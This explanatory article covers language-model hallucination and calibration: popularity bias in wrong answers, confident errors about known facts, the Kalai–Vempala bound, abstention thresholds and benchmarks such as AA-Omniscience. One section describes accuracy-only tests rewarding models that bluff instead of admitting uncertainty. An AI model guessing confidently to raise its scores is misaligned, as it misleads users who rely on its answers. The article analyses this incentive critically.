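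In the last step of its computation, a model gives every possible token a score $s$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The following example uses invented scores and treats each name as one token. The second film is one whose director is well documented.

| Candidate | Score, *The Salt Ledger* | Probability | Score, well-documented film | Probability |
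|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director | 1 | 7% | 6 | 91% |
| A famous producer | 3.5 | 81% | 3.5 | 8% |
| Five other names together | 0 each | 12% | 0 each | 1% |

The wrong answer for the first film gets almost as much probability as the right answer for the second. The leading name's probability depends on how far its score is above the other names' scores, so a wrong name can get a high probability just because the right one has a low score.

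Some evidence fits this simplified picture. *Popular but Wrong* compared facts with similar co-occurrence counts and found that models did better when the count was high relative to the subject's popularity. For example, sixty documents that mention both a film and the correct answer may be enough if few people write about the film, but too few if the film has many other associations.

### What models name when they are wrong

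The same researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all now old. They used Wikidata to build questions about who directed a film, who performed a song, and in which city a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and the association between a question's subject and its answer by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. The table gives the range for the five open-weight models.

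| Question set | Questions | Wrong answers more popular than the right one | Wrong answers mentioned more often with the subject than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 10,964 | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song performers | 2,157 | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Players' birthplaces | 13,309 | 69–79% | 33–47% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the right one, depending on the question set.

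The baseline for these percentages is about half, because that is how often a wrong answer would be more popular than the right one if a model drew both from the same pool without regard to fame. The figures for films and songs are close to that, so they are weak evidence that models favour famous names. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong directors were typically less well known than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21.

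The birthplace results are more convincing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong cities had a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the right ones, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, so it named the same large cities repeatedly. A large city is a sensible guess, since more people are born there, but the models were overconfident in their guesses. Llama 3 8B got 13% of birthplaces right with an average confidence of 60%, and Qwen2.5-32B got 8% right with an average confidence of 80%.

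The researchers then tested whether confidence in wrong answers rose with popularity. For films and songs, all six models were more confident in wrong answers that often appear with the subject on Wikipedia. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66, with the popularity of the subject and the answer held constant. For birthplaces the correlation was almost absent, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and a city. Confidence was less consistently related to the popularity of the wrong answer itself, with a positive correlation in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set they analysed.

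The researchers measured confidence as the plain average of the answer's token probabilities, which may explain part of this. As with the length-normalised probability, easily predicted tokens can raise this average and mask a low probability on the token that matters. Famous names are probably easier to complete than obscure ones, so they would get higher averages even if the choice of name were no more certain. The researchers also describe their findings as correlational, since they had no access to the training text and did not vary it.

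### Using popularity to correct confidence

Adding popularity to the model's own confidence improved the ranking of answers but reduced calibration error barely more than ordinary rescaling did (see the previous section).

The correction is a small neural network, which the researchers trained separately for each model and question set, using half of the graded answers and testing on the other half. For their main results they also removed answers where necessary, so that no set was overwhelmingly right or wrong. A tester who wants to use such a correction on new questions needs to know how well it transfers. The researchers tested this with the original proportions of right and wrong answers:

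| Training data for the correction | ECE, confidence only | ECE, with co-occurrence | AUROC, confidence only | AUROC, with co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and question set | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.835 | 0.876 |
| A different model | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.830 | 0.861 |
| A different question set | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.828 | 0.845 |

Part of the improvement in ranking remains when the correction is applied to a new model or type of question, but calibration gets much worse, with or without the co-occurrence count. A tester should therefore refit the correction on graded answers from the model and type of question being tested.

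Using the co-occurrence count is also close to looking the answer up. A film's Wikipedia article usually names its director, so a right answer nearly always shares some articles with the film. For the open-weight models, the median was 11 to 24 shared articles for right directors and 0 or 1 for wrong ones. The count is an easy way to catch errors, but it adds outside information and is weak evidence of how reliable the model's own confidence is. When the models estimated the count themselves, most of the benefit disappeared. The method correctly sorted 77.1% of answers into right and wrong with confidence alone, 82.6% with Wikipedia's counts and 78.2% with the models' estimates.

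### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

The August 2026 study *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* seems to show a much stronger effect, but most of the drop in accuracy it found comes from the way the researchers built the questions. The accuracy of its 22 open-weight models fell sharply as the chosen option grew more popular, while their confidence hardly changed.

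The researchers wrote six versions of each of 12,210 questions, with different wrong options. According to the paper's appendix, the grouped figures come from a version called the "popular trap", in which all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. The researchers scored popularity relative to the most popular option in the question, which always gets 1. In a popular trap that option is always wrong, so almost all the highly popular choices (those scoring above 0.7) are errors. A program that chose at random would show a similar drop in accuracy. On questions the models could answer unaided, 99.8% of the errors went to an option more popular than the right one, but this means little because every wrong option in a popular trap is more popular.

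A fairer test is whether accuracy drops when popular wrong options replace random ones. It did not drop for the 22 models, which averaged 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% when every wrong option was less popular than the right one. The researchers also point out that 29% of the errors in the popular trap became right answers in that last version. Since average accuracy hardly changed, about as many answers must have gone from right to wrong.

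Some newer models did answer less accurately when the wrong options were popular. On 874 questions that require combining several facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% with popular ones and 67.3% with less popular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. The researchers had only these models' answers, not their probabilities, so the results show that popular options can mislead a model but not how confident it was.

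The 22 older models were about as confident in their popular choices, nearly all of which were wrong, as in their obscure ones, 45% of which were right. Their confidence was therefore of little use for spotting errors.

### Why repeated sampling misses a stable error

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If ten answers all wrongly name Marten Hale as the director of *The Salt Ledger*, their entropy is zero, the same as if they all named the right director.

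If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability $p$ in each sample, the chance that all ten samples agree on it is $p^{10}$:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Chance of ten identical wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.81 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.81, as in the table of scores, ten samples would usually include at least one other name. At 0.95, all ten would usually give the same wrong name, with no sign of the error. Drawing a hundred samples instead of ten would only measure the model's preference for the wrong answer more precisely.

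To catch a stable error, the tester has to change something other than the random choice of tokens. Asking which films Marten Hale directed might produce a list without *The Salt Ledger*. Rewording the original question, or using a model trained on other text, might produce the name of a different director. None of these checks is certain to work, because the same misleading association can affect all of them.

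### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A weak link can't explain every confident error, because models also make them about facts they can recall. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters by putting a short text in front of questions that a model had answered correctly every time. The text was either a child's request for help with a school project or a story about two students that contained deliberate spelling mistakes. Of the resulting errors, 10% to 40% came with high certainty, depending on the model, questions and measure of certainty.

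A story full of spelling mistakes is not how most people ask questions. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, therefore repeated the experiment with 56 more ordinary prompts, such as requests for help and instructions to be accurate. The procedure had three steps:

1. Ask each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. The fact counts as known only if all six answers match the reference exactly.
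2. Put one of the new prompts in front of the question and ask again. A wrong answer is now an error about a known fact.
3. Measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy. The error counts as highly certain if it passes the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

The three base models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) had learned the answers to about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and one third of those in Natural Questions. With a set of ten ordinary prompts, they still got some of the questions whose answers they had learned wrong, 4% to 5% in TriviaQA and 7% to 11% in Natural Questions. Even an instruction to be truthful could cause an error. One such instruction changed Llama's answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear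 to the Arctic fox.

Among the errors about known facts from these models and their chat versions, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty. When certainty was measured by the probability of the first token, the share for Mistral 7B was 18% of errors on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions, or roughly 1% and 4% of all its known facts.

An answer can also count as "highly certain" without having a high probability. In the earlier study, the threshold for Mistral 7B was a probability of about 0.5 in one setting, and about a fifth of its errors passed it. The chat version was more worrying, since about a fifth of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

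Simhi and colleagues checked their division into known and unknown facts by altering the models' activations. They found the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones and shifted the activations in that direction while the model answered. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about known facts, but only 5% to 7% of those about unknown ones. The difference supports the division, although most errors about known facts remained. Some of those facts may have been only loosely stored, since a model that gives the right answer in 90% of samples would still get all five sampled attempts right 59% of the time.

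Grading mistakes could also have inflated the results. If a model gives a correct answer with high confidence but in an unexpected form, exact matching counts it as a confident error. The researchers read 40 supposed errors and found one that was essentially correct. That rate is too low to explain the main result, though 40 is a small sample.

The highly certain errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the highly certain errors under two different groups of prompts overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. An error that recurs under different prompts is hard to detect by repeating the question. In the earlier study, Simhi and colleagues tested several ways of declining to answer when certainty is low, and the one based on the variety of sampled answers missed the most errors. In the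 later study, classifiers trained on activations caught more of the highly certain errors than methods based on certainty did.

Neither study measured fact frequency, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers tended to be popular names. A tester could find out by recording the popularity of both the right answer and the wrong one.

### Facts that appear only once in training

A theoretical argument also connects errors with fact frequency. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that closely imitates its training text must state some falsehoods, even if the text contains none. The rate of these falsehoods depends on the share of facts that the text states exactly once.

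The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. A birthday is arbitrary, unlike the sum of two numbers. If one birthday statement were removed from the training text, the rest would still give that person's birthday unless the removed statement was the only one that did. The share of birthday statements that are the only one for that person therefore estimates how often the next birthday statement from the same source would give a birthday missing from the text, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. A model that imitates the source will give birthdays it has never seen about as often as the source gives new ones, but its training text doesn't contain the right dates, so nearly all of these birthdays will be wrong.

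Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer, and $s$ is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by $N$. $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

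Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. Then $s$ is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.005. The third is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about $s$, so the bound could not be much higher. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90, making the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

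The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each right answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern helps the model guess.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- Users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. A test that gives every person equal weight would contain more rare birthdays, and the bound doesn't apply to it directly.
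- The model is calibrated, so $\delta$ is small.

Calibration, in the sense used here, compares how often the model gives answers to which it assigns relatively high probability with how often those answers appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show why ordinary training keeps the difference small. If a model gave such answers too often, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements.

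A model can avoid errors by declining to answer. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Their theorem allows for training text that contains "I don't know", but a calibrated model can produce that phrase only about as often as it appears in the text. Later training can teach a model to abstain more often, though the model then imitates the text less closely. Whether developers do this depends partly on whether tests reward guessing.

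Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share of facts that appeared once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate rose only half as fast as the share, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration also rose. When they trained language models on biographies, the rate of false statements also rose with the share of facts that appeared once.

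They then repeated some of the training examples, in some cases as few as 5%, to make the models favour the facts in them. This cut false statements by up to 40%, while accuracy in completing prompts stayed about the same. The models had become more likely to state facts they had learned well when the prompt didn't call for a particular fact, which doesn't help a user who asks about a rare one.

For real models, the bound is best read as a minimum. It gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times in the training text, but Kandpal and colleagues found that models often miss these facts too. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of their original bound becomes uninformative when the training text is large enough, unless we make a further assumption about how probability is spread over unseen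 statements.

The theorem also predicts low-confidence errors. A calibrated model that was never trained on someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so ten sampled answers would all differ 88% of the time. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai fit this pattern, and semantic entropy would have flagged them. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the rarity of the fact can't be the only reason. The model may have learned a date that its training text links with a similar name, or later training may have made it overconfident. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

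## Deciding when to rely on an answer

Whether to rely on an answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. An 80% chance of being right may be enough for an answer in a pub quiz but not for an inscription on a gravestone.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and abstention scores 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

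$$p - (1-p)c$$

This is above 0 only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold.

| Cost of a wrong answer ($c$) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The user has to choose $c$, which compares the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. Declining can also have a downside, such as the time it takes to look up the fact. If declining loses $d$ points, the threshold falls to $(c-d)/(1+c)$, so with $c = 9$ and $d = 1$ it is 80% instead of 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule of this kind gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

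### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Plain accuracy sets $c$ to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who bluff in written exams, for example by writing "September 30" when they know only that an event happened in autumn.

Developers use test scores to choose training data, training methods and the models they release. If most tests reward guessing, this selection favours models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten influential tests and finds only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. That test, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair reply with factual errors.

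They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy was almost 5 points lower than o4-mini's because o4-mini guessed more often. When both models were instructed to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

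Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. To test the idea, they gave four leading models of late 2025 a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows results without a stated rule:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at $c = 1$ | Score at $c = 1$ with safeguard |
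|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard improved every model's score when errors were penalized, but it would have lowered every model's rank on an accuracy leaderboard. When the rule was stated, models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty, including zero. At zero, they picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

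This supports the claim about incentives, but the experiment changed only prompts and scoring, so it doesn't show that developers would build different models if the tests changed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument altogether. They argue that a transformer always produces a next token and that its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge of the world. In their view, it therefore has no basis for deciding when to abstain, and only an outside check can prevent false answers. They cite their own experiments with a check that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks those that fail.

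Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiments show that an outside check can work, but they don't rule out incentives. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens, and a model can learn when to produce it. GPT-5-mini declined far more questions than o4-mini and made about a quarter as many errors. The success of semantic entropy and of classifiers on activations also shows that a model's outputs and internal state contain some information about whether it is right. Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that rewards can't supply missing facts is better supported.

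### Whether models apply a stated threshold

The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker response. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. The models still answered almost every question, even at high penalties. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

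The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below zero, because their stated confidence was too high. The questions tested reasoning as well as recall.

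In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold, so a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is considering how likely it is to be right.

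Confidence can still influence whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates a model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. That threshold may be far from the one set in the prompt. Moon cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the prompt set the threshold at only 10%.

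Applying the threshold outside the model is therefore safer. Moon did this with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, after recalibrating it on graded answers. With a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" instruction, they answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. At $c = 1$, the models scored about 0.18 points per question with the outside threshold and 0.05 with the instruction. At a threshold of 75%, the difference was too small to be clear.

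### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the test with four grades introduced earlier, penalizes errors. Jackson and colleagues built it for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system drafts questions from authoritative sources and revises or discards unclear ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

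If $R$ replies are right, $W$ wrong, $P$ partially correct and $A$ abstentions, the two main measures besides accuracy are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{R - W}{R + W + P + A}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W + P + A}$$

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a model. The net score is the scoring rule with $c = 1$, so answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. It can be low for a model that is often wrong when it answers, as in this invented example:

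| 100 questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 5.6% |
| Attempted accuracy | 86% | 67% |
| Net score | 50 | 5 |

Y's low hallucination rate comes from its 85 abstentions. Someone who already has an answer needs attempted accuracy, which is much higher for X. Attempted accuracy also shows how harmful errors can be before a model's answers do more harm than good on average. X's total score is positive when $c$ is below 6, and Y's only when $c$ is below 2. Y scores higher than X only when $c$ is above 10, but declining every question would then score higher than either model.

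When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These figures imply that about 12% of its replies were wrong and 9% were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate was a little over half, even though it led on accuracy and net score. Its attempted accuracy was between 79% and about 87%, depending on how many of the 9% were abstentions. On average, then, its answers to these questions were less reliable than the 90% needed when $c = 9$.

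Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it can store far fewer facts than a frontier model, but it can still get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer most of the questions it would get wrong.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most scores fell as a result, so they are not comparable with scores from the earlier version. Artificial Analysis also compared results on public and private questions for 86 models. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models gained an advantage from training on the public questions.

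Kalai and colleagues complain that the main leaderboards rarely include hallucination tests. AA-Omniscience is an exception, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests that make up the company's general ranking of models.

### Accuracy against the share of questions answered

A single attempted accuracy figure describes a model at one level of caution. To measure others, a tester can sort graded answers from most to least confident and calculate the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Plotting these figures against the share of questions answered gives a curve that ends at plain accuracy, where the model answers everything. If the model's confidence is informative, accuracy rises as the share answered falls.

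Wang and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it. This area depends on both how much the model knows and how well it judges its own answers, because a model with random confidence would have a flat curve and an area equal to its overall accuracy. A more knowledgeable model can therefore have a larger area than one that is better at spotting its own errors.

A curve for all questions together can mislead someone who asks mainly about rare facts. In this invented test, a model answers 1,000 questions about common facts and 1,000 about rare ones, and its confidence is either high or low:

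| Facts | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Total score, $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | High | 700 | 680 | 97% | 620 |
| Common | Low | 300 | 220 | 73% | −20 |
| Rare | High | 300 | 180 | 60% | −180 |
| Rare | Low | 700 | 140 | 20% | −1,540 |

If the tester keeps only the high-confidence answers, the combined curve shows 86% accuracy with half of the questions answered, well above the 75% threshold. Separate curves show 97% accuracy for common facts but 60% for rare ones, so a user should reject even confident answers about rare facts. Combining the two groups hides this difference, just as errors in two frequency bands cancelled out in the earlier calibration example.

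The table also shows why the height of the curve alone can't set the cut-off. The model's accuracy on all common facts is 90%, which is above the threshold, but the low-confidence answers among them are right only 73% of the time and lower the total. The user should stop adding answers when the accuracy of the next ones falls below the threshold, even if the average for all those kept is still above it.

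A cut-off can fail when the questions change. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. When he calibrated on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the models were too cautious. TriviaQA mostly concerns popular subjects, while his PopQA sample covered all levels of popularity equally, so we would expect these results if calibration differs by frequency. But the two sets also differ in other ways, and Moon didn't test frequency bands separately.

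Each band needs enough graded answers to set a cut-off. At a threshold of 75%, a rule for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 did worse than declining every question when calibrated on 100 answers, and slightly better when calibrated on 200. Using all 2,540 available answers improved the result only a little more.

### Disagreement as a signal to abstain

A model's answer to a question may change when it works through the question in steps. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between the two answers to decide when a model should abstain. It tests nine models on 1,433 questions that each require several facts, drawn from six sets. One question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The steps are to list the founding members, name their capitals and pick the northernmost.

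Each model answered the question directly, then with all the steps in one prompt, and then with one step per prompt. The researchers had checked every set of steps by hand, so faulty steps couldn't cause the answers to disagree. Under their rule, the model keeps its direct answer if the step-by-step answer agrees and otherwise answers "I don't know".

Working in steps often made the smaller models more accurate, by as much as 29 percentage points. For GPT-5.1 the change ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 8. Disagreement was still a useful warning for GPT-5.1, as these averages over the six sets show:

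| Signal to abstain, GPT-5.1 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model says it isn't sure of its answer | 0.67 |
| The direct answer disagrees with the answer from all steps in one prompt | 0.73 |
| Either of these | 0.76 |

Combining the signals helps because they catch different errors. Looking for disagreement, like repeated sampling, misses wrong answers that stay the same. On CRAG, one of the six sets, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, and asking whether it was sure worked better than looking for disagreement.

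Madhwal and colleagues also report F1 scores for detecting errors, which combine the share of abstentions that avoided a wrong answer with the share of wrong answers caught. Disagreement scored higher than asking "are you sure?" in 17 of the 18 comparisons in their main table. But a rule that abstains too much can still have a high F1. Qwen3-8B answered only 11.7% of the questions in one set correctly, so rejecting every answer would give an F1 of 0.94, higher than the 0.91 for disagreement. On that set, the AUROC for disagreement was barely higher than for asking (0.65 against 0.64).

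Switching to the step-by-step answer when the answers disagree is unreliable, because both were wrong in 67% of the disagreements that the researchers analysed for frontier models. The method also uses more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer, and it needs a question that divides into steps. The study did not separate common facts from rare ones.

### Judging a single answer

These measurements can be combined to judge one answer, provided that someone has already tested the same model on similar questions and graded the results:

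1. Place the fact in a frequency band, using a count or a popularity proxy that doesn't depend on the model's answer.
2. Ask for the fact in other forms, each in a new conversation. Reword the question, reverse it, add a comparison, or divide it into steps.
3. Find the graded answers in the same band that had similar confidence and gave the same result in these checks. The share that were right is the estimate of $p$.
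4. Choose $c$ and compare $p$ with $c/(1+c)$.

Suppose a museum is preparing a panel about the Orsel Bridge and asks a model when its engineer, Tilda Maravec, died. The model answers 1931, with a stated confidence of 90%. Her encyclopedia page has about ten readers a month, which puts the fact in the rarest band. If the museum finds a document that gives the date while looking for a count, it should use that document instead of continuing to assess the model's answer.

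The museum can divide the question about her year of death into steps by asking separately for her year of birth and her age at death. The model gives 1868 and 63, which again makes 1931. Two rewordings of the original question also produce 1931. The model's answer is also that she outlived Gustave Eiffel, who died in 1923, whichever name comes first in the question. All the answers agree, but an error that the model makes consistently could have passed the same checks.

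The museum can't take the 90% at face value. In the invented test above, only 180 of the 300 confident answers about rare facts were right. Suppose the tester had run the same checks on all 300:

| Confident answers about rare facts | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks agreed | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| At least one check disagreed | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The best estimate for 1931 is therefore 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If a wrong date on the panel would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good ($c = 9$), the threshold is 90%, and the museum should find a written source or leave the date out. With $c = 3$ the threshold is 75%, which is within the margin of error, so the estimate doesn't settle whether to use the date. A volunteer who only needs to put a box of old photographs in rough order might set $c$ at 1, which lowers the threshold to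 50%, and could use the date.
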